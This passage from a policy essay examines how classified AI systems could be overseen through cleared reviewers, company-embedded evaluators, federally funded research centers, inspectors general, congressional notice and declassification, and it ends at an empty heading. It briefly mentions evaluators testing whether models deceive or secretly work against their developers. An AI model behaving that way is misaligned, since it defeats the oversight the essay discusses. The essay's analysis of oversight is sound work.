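The law does not let the board review the safety of the weapons themselves, but it does let the board see weapons information needed to judge a facility. A similar rule for AI might let a board inspect the data center that runs a secret model, and learn something about the model, without judging whether the model is safe to use. Such a review would leave out most of what AI reviewers care about.

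The board's access has also depended on how the department interprets the law. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which restricted what the board could see. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that some of these limits had no basis in the board's original statute and broke with long-standing practice. The department replaced the order in June 2020, but Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reports that the revision did not end concerns about access. The two sides later reached an agreement that held for about four years, but the dispute now "appears to be back", according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access*, which cites an April 29 letter from the board to Energy Secretary Chris Wright.

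Under the replacement order, the board may request only existing documents from the department, according to the Department of Energy's *Desk Reference*. This is a reasonable limit on paperwork, but it would be a serious problem in AI review. If an agency has never measured how often its model misidentifies people, a reviewer would have no document to request. An AI reviewer would need the right to run new tests or to have someone run them.

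In 2020 the board had resident inspectors at five of the department's ten active defense nuclear sites, GAO reported. An inspector who walks through a plant every week can notice a problem that nobody has written down. The AEC's isotope reviewers, by contrast, worked mostly by mail and had to rely on what applicants told them.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews government counterterrorism programs. Congress created it after the 9/11 Commission recommended such a body, and gave it access to classified records. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them to six-year terms.

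Its best-known report, from January 2014, concerned a program in which the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. Judges on the surveillance court had renewed the program about every 90 days since 2006. The privacy board concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorize the program and that the government should end it.

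Officials had defended the program with classified examples of its successes. The board examined them and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An outsider without a clearance could not have checked each example. The board's review is strong evidence that cleared outsiders can correct an agency's account of its own work.

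However, the board did not discover the program; it began its review after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it to journalists in June 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, shortly after a federal appeals court ruled against it. The board probably influenced Congress's decision, but so did the leak and the court.

The board lost its quorum in 2025. On January 21 a White House official emailed two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, and the president fired them when they refused, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair was already due to leave, which left one member, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the members had already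 approved.

In May a federal judge ruled that the firings were illegal and ordered the government to reinstate the two members. On July 1 the D.C. Circuit suspended that order (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the fired board members. The appeals court then postponed its hearing until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). A history of the lawsuit written after that postponement lists it as ongoing (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

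The government only had to remove enough members to stop the board from starting new reviews, and did not need to withdraw anyone's clearance or hide any files.

### Outside lawyers in a secret court

The surveillance court normally hears only from the government. Since 2015, the law has required its judges to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find an appointment inappropriate. Most of these advisers are private lawyers, and all must be eligible for clearances. They argue points that the government's lawyers may have no reason to raise, such as how a request affects privacy.

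The judges choose the pool of advisers and decide which cases need one and which case materials are relevant for the adviser to see. This makes the advisers independent of the intelligence agencies, but they depend on the judges to call them.

The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*. Many are for surveillance of one person under settled rules, so the judges could follow the law while consulting an adviser in only a small fraction of cases. The share of all applications in which an adviser took part is therefore a poor measure of the system.

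A better measure comes from other figures that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish each year: how many advisers the courts appointed, who they were, and how many times judges found that an appointment was not appropriate. Eight appointments and no such findings would suggest that judges usually wanted outside advice on hard questions, while eight appointments and forty findings would suggest that they usually did not. Citizens could make this comparison without reading any secret files, but they still could not see whether a judge had failed to notice that a question was new, or whether an adviser's argument had changed a decision.

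An agency could publish the same kind of figures for AI, showing how many secret systems met its criteria for outside review, how many got it, and how often an official decided that a system did not need it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies also keep secrets from outsiders, though for different legal reasons. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to outside evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. The argument for giving reviewers security clearances is similar.

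In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees, including company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up the right to veto their publications but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

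Three weeks later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that study, the company could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the October categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

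A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the redacted material. On December 4 Anthropic refused, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI development. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. It also reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. Readers have to take much of the reasoning behind that finding on trust.

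A verdict without the evidence behind it tells outside experts much less in AI than it would in an older field. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two engineers who disagree about whether a steel beam will hold can usually agree on how to test it, but two AI evaluators may disagree about whether a test measures anything useful.

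OpenAI announced its own program in November, with four outside organizations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to be much more restrictive. The nonprofit Transluce, which will study the company's tests for deception and similar behavior, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will look for signs of this in training, testing and internal use. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of its agreement.

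The terms differ in ways that would also matter for classified programs:

| Term | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Publication | The company cannot veto it | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Two reports; information from talks with employees needs company confirmation or independent evidence |
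| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Transluce can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Apollo can explain how they affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A short delay would let the company fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but a delay with no fixed end could let the company block publication entirely.

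The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the closest parallel to classification. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about models that OpenAI has released. A company's newest and most capable systems are often unreleased, so the public may learn least about them.

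The other two organizations are METR, which will study OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests independence, but an evaluator that might later be sold has a reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers.

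Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, who are there by law. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay appeared a month before the detailed terms, but nothing in those terms gives METR a legal right to stay.

People who hold clearances generally have to submit their writing to the government before publishing it, and officials can remove classified passages. A government could copy one provision from the companies' agreements and promise cleared reviewers that they may always report that a passage has been removed and how much their conclusion depends on it. This would seldom reveal a secret, and it would help readers judge how far to trust what remains.

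### Research centers as assessors

Under the executive order on classified testing, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. In an October 2026 Federation of American Scientists proposal, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu objected that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch mistakes.

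Liu wants the Pentagon to designate federally funded research centers as third-party assessors. These are private organizations, some attached to universities, that work for the government under long-term agreements. Liu lists centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to the government's program for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors check a service's security before an agency authorizes its use.

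Liu separately recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to powerful models. A bank or power company could then see how to qualify.

The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would test. Under federal contracting rules, they are also expected to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. They would not have to wait years for clearances or build secure laboratories.

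Reviewers need to be independent of the NSA as well as the companies. The Pentagon sponsors the centers, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The center that the proposal names at the Institute for Defense Analyses does most of its work for the NSA, so its staff would be criticizing their main customer if they found that the agency's benchmark was badly designed. Sponsors also review these centers at least every five years to decide whether to keep supporting them.

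Suppose a center reports that the NSA's benchmark gives models too few attempts at each task. Under the proposal, that report could go to the agencies that designed the benchmark, and they would decide whether to change it. Reviewers outside those agencies might never learn that the center had objected.

The warhead dispute of 1990 suggests that this is not inevitable. The three nuclear weapons laboratories were also federally funded research centers, sponsored by the Energy Department, yet their directors contradicted the department's reassurances in front of senators. They had advantages that a defense center testing AI might lack. A Senate committee had asked for their views in public, the department could not easily replace them, and safety problems gave them an argument for more work on warheads. A center that reported a flaw in an NSA test might gain nothing and annoy its sponsor.

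Congress could improve the proposal without creating new laboratories. It could have another department sponsor the assessor, or bar the NSA from deciding whether to renew the center's agreement. It could also require the center to send its findings to people outside the Defense Department and to publish how many changes it recommended and how many the NSA accepted.

Even then, Liu's plan would cover only secret tests of commercial models, mainly for their hacking abilities. It would not assign anyone to review AI systems that the Pentagon built for itself. The same centers could review those too, but they would be less suitable because some of them help develop the Pentagon's technology and might end up judging their colleagues' work.

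### What a clearance does to a reviewer

The most basic objection to cleared reviewers is that the executive branch grants clearances and can take them away. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess decisions to deny or revoke one. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after advising against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Officials mainly cited his character and associations, but his advice was also part of the case against him. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

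Fixed terms, written reasons for any removal and a right to appeal would make it harder to remove a critic quietly. Such protection has limits, since the privacy board's members had six-year terms and still lost their jobs within days. It also helps if someone outside the agency appoints the reviewers. A House committee chose the Drell panel and judges choose the surveillance court's advisers, so an agency that dislikes them cannot simply pick replacements. The agency could still obstruct them by denying clearances. Requiring officials to tell Congress whenever a reviewer loses a clearance or a place on an access list would at least make such obstruction visible to Congress.

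A shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle at first. Nuclear weapons had existed for 45 years when the Drell panel met, and many retired physicists knew the subject and had held clearances. AI safety is much younger, and many of its specialists work at companies, universities or nonprofits that have never handled classified information. Suppose a hundred people can test a new model for deception and eight of them have clearances. If five of the eight work for the agency or its suppliers, only three can review its model independently. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the supply of evaluators is limited even for work that doesn't require a clearance.

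The government could sponsor clearances for a pool of specialists before any particular project needed them. It could also have researchers without clearances design a test on a public model that resembled the secret one, then have cleared staff run the test on the real system and report the score. This would work well for measuring how often a model misreads blurred photographs, but less well for judging whether an intelligence agency should use the model at all, because the researchers would not know what it was for or who would be affected.

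Cleared reviewers may also come to think like the staff of the program they review. They spend time with the staff, hear about the threats the program faces and may hope for another appointment. Requiring clearances adds to the problem because it favors people who have already worked in secret programs. John Foster, who served on the Drell panel, later chaired a panel on the nuclear stockpile that reported to Congress. Its other members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy. In a letter to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) reported a "disturbing gap" between the government's policy of maintaining a safe and reliable stockpile and its efforts to carry out that policy. The criticism was blunt, but the panel wanted the government to do more for the weapons program. Former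 insiders may be very good at finding technical faults and still rarely ask whether a program should exist.

Something similar can happen without clearances. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to step aside. That standard may be unrealistic in a field this small, but companies and agencies can require reviewers to disclose their ties and to wait before taking a job with the organization they reviewed. They can also mix specialists with people from other fields, as ACHRE wanted for classified human research. A civil liberties lawyer may miss an error in a model's code but is more likely than a specialist to ask what happens to a person the model flags.

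The last objection is that a reviewer who has signed a secrecy agreement cannot resign and tell the press exactly what went wrong. Officials can also cite the reviewer's participation as a sign that outsiders approved the program, even if the reviewer objected. For the hypothetical panel chair whose memo quoted classified results, that would be worse than having no role, because officials would be using her name to support a project she had tried to stop.

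But secrecy agreements cover classified information, not every opinion about a program. When the privacy board reviewed the telephone records program, the two members who disagreed with its legal conclusion published statements explaining why. Readers could compare both sides even though some of the files stayed secret. Cleared AI reviewers would need the right to publish their dissents and votes from the start. Without it, the public could not tell a unanimous approval from a three-to-two decision in which the only two AI specialists had voted no.

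## Access for inspectors general, auditors and Congress

Outside reviewers need an agency to admit them to a secret program. Inspectors general already work inside the agencies they investigate, and their staff hold clearances. They can open an inquiry without an invitation, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. But they usually review a project only after officials have approved and started it.

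### The right to records and the power to stop an inquiry

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives most federal inspectors general a right to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from companies and other outsiders. The CIA did not get a statutory inspector general until 1989. Until then, its inspectors, including the one who reported on the MKULTRA drug tests in 1963, depended entirely on the director. An assessment in the CIA's *Briefing Book for the DDCI* found that the inspector general's office had known of questionable activities, some of which continued for years with the approval of top management. Lawrence Houston, the general counsel who had called the LSD experiment on Frank Olson negligent, still thought the inspector should report only to the director, because he feared that any other arrangement would end "absolute candor".

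The 1989 law was a compromise. Kaiser (1989), in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, found that it gave the new office more autonomy than the old one had, but less than inspectors general had elsewhere. The president appoints the CIA's inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice. The inspector can question any employee or contractor, and employees who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs. But under the U.S. Code, the director supervises the inspector and can stop an inquiry. The heads of other national security agencies have similar powers:

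| Agency | What its head can do | Grounds | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Stop an inquiry or subpoena | To protect vital national security interests | The director sends Congress classified reasons within seven days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Stop an inquiry | To protect vital national security interests | The director sends Congress reasons within seven days |
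| Defense Department | Stop an inquiry or subpoena, or cut off information | To preserve national security interests | The inspector general sends Congress a statement within 30 days |
| Energy Department | Cut off nuclear and intelligence information | To protect national security or prevent significant harm to it | The secretary tells the inspector general within seven days, and Congress gets a statement |

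Under the U.S. Code, the defense secretary's power covers sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. A secret AI model that recommends targets would fall under at least one of these categories. The energy secretary's power, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, covers Restricted Data, the legal term for nuclear weapons information. The secretary could therefore deny the department's inspector general the records of a model that helped design warheads.

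Using these powers has a drawback for officials, because they have to alert Congress. If few people know about a program, a notice that the secretary has stopped an audit of it may be the first sign that it exists. But nobody has to tell the public, and an official who delivers records slowly, or delivers the wrong ones, hasn't formally stopped an audit and so doesn't trigger the notice.

### The CIA's secret prisons

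In late 2002 and early 2003, the head of the CIA's clandestine service told the inspector general, John Helgerson, about two incidents at the agency's secret overseas prisons. One detainee had died, and officers might have used unauthorized methods on another. Helgerson's office also heard from employees who feared the work violated human rights. The office opened a broad review in January 2003. Investigators conducted more than 100 interviews, collected more than 38,000 pages of documents and watched videotapes of interrogations.

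The CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) described mock executions, threats with a handgun and a power drill, and other methods that officers had apparently used without authorization. It also described the death of a detainee after four days of detention and brutal interrogation. The investigators accepted that the program had produced useful intelligence, but found it much harder to tell whether particular techniques had produced information the CIA could not have got otherwise.

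Their finding about waterboarding matters most for the design of review. The Justice Department approved the technique in August 2002 based on a description in which an interrogator applied a small amount of water to a cloth in a controlled way. On the tapes, investigators saw an interrogator continuously pouring large volumes of water. The lawyers had approved a milder technique than the one officers used, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the approval.

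It is hard to say how much the review changed. The CIA's director issued formal guidelines on confinement and interrogation in January 2003, as the review was starting. The CIA Inspector General noted that officers who completed a new interrogation course had to sign an acknowledgment of the rules. The agency did not waterboard anyone after March 2003, more than a year before Helgerson finished. The director suspended the harshest techniques weeks after Helgerson finished, but the CIA resumed some of them that summer. In 2005 the Justice Department approved the techniques again, in opinions that quoted Helgerson's findings. President Barack Obama ended the program in 2009.

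For years, few people could read the review. According to the CIA Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004), Helgerson sent a copy to Brent Scowcroft, who chaired the White House's Intelligence Oversight Board and had requested one. The leaders of the congressional intelligence committees received it in 2004, but most members had to wait until 2006. The public got a substantial version on August 24, 2009, through a records lawsuit that produced the ACLU's *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2009). A fuller release in 2016 added details about psychologists who worked as interrogators and about the use of cold water, according to Document Afterlives' *CIA OIG Special Review*.

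In November 2005 CIA officers destroyed the videotapes, as Helms and Gottlieb had destroyed the MKULTRA files, but the review preserved a description of what was on them.

### Inspecting the inspector

In 2007 Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, asked one of his advisers to examine how Helgerson's office worked. Some officers had complained that its investigations were slow and unfair. In early 2008, Hayden announced that Helgerson had agreed to changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his investigators and an official to check the quality of their work.

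People whose careers depend on an investigation deserve protection from a careless one, and they already had some because they could respond to drafts. The agency's medical office, for instance, commented on a draft of the detention review in a January 2004 memo, since released (CIA, 2004). But an inspector who knows that the director can order an inquiry into his office has a reason to be lenient with the director's favorite programs.

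Inspectors general have a council that handles complaints about its members, which seems a better place for such disputes. But Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that GAO had found flaws in the system for overseeing inspectors general, and that the Trump administration had put a hold on the council's funding in 2025.

### What auditors and legislators can see

GAO, Congress's audit agency, has done little work at the CIA since the early 1960s. It can sue most agencies that refuse to hand over records, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies must generally cooperate with GAO, but in most cases must keep information about intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding out of its audits. GAO could probably study how the CIA recruits AI engineers,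 but it would have much more trouble finding out whether one of the agency's models mistranslates intercepted messages. Intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon are more open, and two of them answered GAO's recent survey on military AI.

The Pentagon reports each year on its special access programs to the four congressional committees that oversee defense and its budget. It normally has to notify them 30 days before it starts a new program. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary of defense can leave information out of these reports and give it only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Those eight legislators would then be responsible for overseeing the program without being able to discuss it with their colleagues.

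Covert actions have a similar rule. The president must usually inform both intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit notice to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. Since 2010, the other committee members have been entitled to a general description, and after 180 days the president must either give them the full notice or explain why not.

Part of the CIA Inspector General's detention review covered how the agency had consulted Congress. CIA officials had briefed the committees' leaders, and the agency's general counsel recalled that none of them had expressed concern. But Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had written to him in February 2003 that the methods raised "profound policy questions." She also urged the agency not to destroy a videotape, but she had no power to stop either the methods or the destruction.

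In July Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about the Bush administration's secret wiretapping program. He wrote by hand because he couldn't show the letter to his staff. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program, let alone endorse it, without expert help.

AI would make Rockefeller's problem worse. A senator who hears that a model is 97 percent accurate needs to know what data the testers used, whether they tested the version now in service, and what the analysts do when it is wrong. A staff member with technical training would think to ask about these things. At least one cleared technical adviser should be able to attend any briefing on a secret AI system, even if the number of legislators stays at eight.

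### Channels for staff who report wrongdoing

Engineers and analysts inside a program may notice a problem long before an inspector general or a senator does. Under the U.S. Code, employees of the Pentagon's main intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general. So can contractors' employees, such as a cleared engineer at an AI company working for the NSA. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must follow the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely.

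An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a flaw in how an agency runs an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. If an engineer reports that a surveillance model wrongly flags one person in fifty and that managers hid this figure from the official who approved the model, the report should qualify. If the managers disclosed the figure and the official accepted it, the engineer may have only a difference of opinion, even if the errors harm thousands of people.

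The channel can also fail after an inspector general has done the job properly. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, did not forward it to Congress in time. The congressional intelligence committees learned from Atkinson that the complaint existed, and Trump fired him in April 2020.

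Reprisal is harder to prevent in a small secret program because managers can guess who complained. If five engineers saw a failed test, leaving the complainant's name off the report gives little protection. Federal rules forbid punishing whistleblowers, including by revoking their clearances, but intelligence employees generally cannot enforce these rules in court. Officials also sometimes carelessly send complaints to the wrong place. For example, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officials had forwarded complaints about the leaders of a military retirement home to the home itself.

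In September 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced changes to the Pentagon's complaint system, including restrictions on anonymous and repeat complaints. He argued that frivolous accusations were holding up careers. Good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's actions to discourage whistleblowers (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*).

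### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* recounts that their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Two months before his dismissal, Storch had announced an evaluation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's work on AI services and governance, part of a series on the subject (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...*, 2024).

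The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general. Storch and seven others sued because Trump had given neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that he had almost undoubtedly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and remove them again a month later. Government Executive (2025) reported that she called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". Senators had asked the president for his reasons, but he had not replied by the time of the ruling, according to CBS News.

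Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, disagreed with Storch, arguing in a brief described by America First Legal that the Constitution lets the president remove appointed officials at will.

Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now in doubt. The ruling hurts the case of the fired privacy board members, although their board only advises and does not regulate.

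The inspectors' law is different because it lets the president remove them for almost any reason, as long as he explains it first. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may require that explanation, or how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officers. In the first decision on lower-ranking officers since *Slaughter*, a district judge upheld their protections, according to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026). In July 2026 Reyes told both sides in Storch's case to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

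A month's notice would have given Congress time to ask about unfinished investigations and Storch time to hand them over, though it would not have saved his job. In *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, Katz and Alms (2026) describe mass firings, canceled reports and deleted web pages, and conclude that the government is getting less oversight.

### A report that Congress required

Storch's successor, Platte Moring, has shown that the office can still embarrass the administration, although Trump nominated him and Hegseth endorsed him. In September 2026, Moring and two other inspectors general published a report on the war with Iran. Citing Pentagon procurement officials, they wrote that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" of munitions. Hegseth and others had denied press reports of a shortage. The inspectors also disclosed the scale of the damage to American bases.

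In *Inspectors General Live!*, the legal scholar Goldsmith (2026) argues that Moring's report appeared because Congress required it. A law passed in 2013 and later expanded requires quarterly reports on overseas operations that last more than 60 days. In 2019 Trump told his acting defense secretary to stop these reports, but the acting inspector general, Glenn Fine, replied that he had a legal duty to write them and continued. Hegseth could have tried to stop Moring's report on national security grounds. Goldsmith thinks it is debatable whether that power applied, and if Hegseth had used it, he and Moring would both have had to tell Congress.

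Congress could require a report on secret AI systems similar to the quarterly report on Iran. When the law sets a deadline, an inspector general does not have to decide each time whether a subject is worth a fight with the secretary. The Iran report was also public, although the full mission statement for the war is classified.

### Audits of military AI

The DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office made two recommendations. By the time it was published, the inspector general had confirmed that officials had carried out one, but they had only agreed to the other. In June 2026 the inspector general's office announced its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026). The ability to follow up is an advantage over a temporary panel such as the one that reviewed nuclear warheads in 1990.

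An announcement by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists a classified report, dated February 10, 2026, on a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has integrated Maven, a system that uses AI to find objects in imagery. The listing is the closest public evidence that an inspector general has examined a secret AI program, but outsiders know little more than the report's title and date. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) states that no redacted version is available of another classified report from that month, on intelligence sharing in the Pacific.

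Unclassified audits are more informative. MeriTalk reports that the inspector general found missing security controls on the connections to Advana, a Pentagon platform that collects data from 437 systems for analysis. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, another inspector general found that officials had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which created "risks for patient safety" and limited the department's ability to monitor errors, according to FedScoop. Doctors and patients can act on that finding. If the Maven evaluation found similar problems, allied soldiers who rely on the system's results may never know.

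### What an inspector needs to examine a model

An inspector reviewing an AI model needs the full results of its evaluations, including the tests it failed and the ones officials abandoned. If a program ran six tests and showed its approving official only the best two, only someone with all six results would know that four were left out.

Logs of actual use are just as important, and inspectors need many of them. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every thousand requests, an inspector who reads 300 randomly chosen records has a 26 percent chance of finding one. With 3,000 records, the chance rises to 95 percent. This assumes that the inspector recognizes the mistake on sight, which may require the original intercepted message or photograph as well as the model's answer. Agencies would have to keep these records and let inspectors search them by computer.

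Agencies would also have to make sure that old models are kept. The CIA's investigators could compare an approved description with a videotape, but an AI inspector may need to rerun the old system with the same instructions and settings to find out why it failed. If the supplier has deleted that version, the logs can show that an error happened but may not show its cause. A contract could require the supplier to preserve each version for several years after the agency stops using it.

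Inspectors general would then need people who can do the testing. Accountants and criminal investigators can establish who signed an approval, but not whether a benchmark measures anything useful. The Pentagon's responsible AI division is already short of staff, and inspectors general would need the same kind of specialist. Sharing a few technical staff among several inspectors general would probably be more realistic than putting a full team in each office.

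Speed may be the hardest requirement. The CIA detention review took about 16 months. If an agency replaced its model every five months, an AI review of that length would appear after the third replacement, and officials could say that it described an obsolete system. The Veterans Affairs study, which took about five months, would be nearly up to date. Inspectors could also send short warnings as soon as they confirmed a fault, and leave responsibility for a longer report. Some findings would stay relevant after a model was replaced, because officials who never checked the first model's errors probably did not check its successors' errors either.

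### Inspection and advance approval

Inspection cannot replace approval beforehand, because it may come after the harm. Helgerson's review began partly in response to a detainee's death, and MKULTRA's tests on unwitting people had run for about a decade before an inspector found them. An inspector general can recommend that a program stop but usually cannot order it to. Before anyone uses a system that helps choose targets, someone with the power to reject it should examine it. A later inspection may be enough for a system that sorts office mail.

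Approval depends on what officials say they will do. An AI program might win approval because officials promise that an analyst will check every match, and six months later the analysts might be approving matches in two seconds each. The committee that approved the program would have no reason to know, but an inspector with the logs could see how long the analysts took and how often they disagreed with the model. Inspectors can also look for projects that officials never submitted for approval, such as those that Edgewood's researchers described as extensions of old ones.

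Inspectors general should not approve systems themselves, since they would later have to investigate their own decisions. It would be better to make each approval conditional on the program staying within its original description. If an inspector found that it had not, the approval would lapse until the original reviewers had reexamined the program. The program manager could still argue that the change was harmless, but would have to convince the reviewers before continuing.

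## Declassification on a timetable

Cleared reviewers and inspectors can examine a secret program while it runs, but citizens cannot judge their work until some of it becomes public. American rules already put a time limit on most secrets, but the usual limits are far too long for AI, and people who ask for earlier release can wait a decade.

### How secrets expire now

*EO 13526* (2010), the executive order on classification, directs the official who first classifies information to set a date or event for its declassification. If the official cannot identify one, the information stays classified for ten years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. A document that draws on several classified sources takes the latest of their declassification dates. A two-page safety verdict that quotes one line from a weapons file classified for 25 years will therefore normally stay secret as long as the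 file does.

Under a second rule, records of permanent historical value lose their classification on December 31 of the 25th year after their creation, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless the agency has an exemption. Several of the nine grounds for exemption could apply to AI, including intelligence methods in use or under development, advanced technology in weapons, and current weaknesses in important systems. Most exempt records are declassified after 50 years. The rest are declassified after 75, unless a panel drawn from several departments agrees to a longer period. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO 2026) replaced the list of exemptions that the panel has approved at each stage.

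The 25-year period can also start late. If an agency files a program's records as a single block, the period starts from the date of the newest record, so the earliest safety reviews in a long AI program could stay closed for decades after its first model was retired.

The Department of Energy's *Openness in Government* notes that President Clinton's 1995 order on automatic declassification did not cover nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act still governs. The review of an AI model that helped design warheads would therefore stay classified until the Energy Department decided to release it.

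### Getting a secret released early

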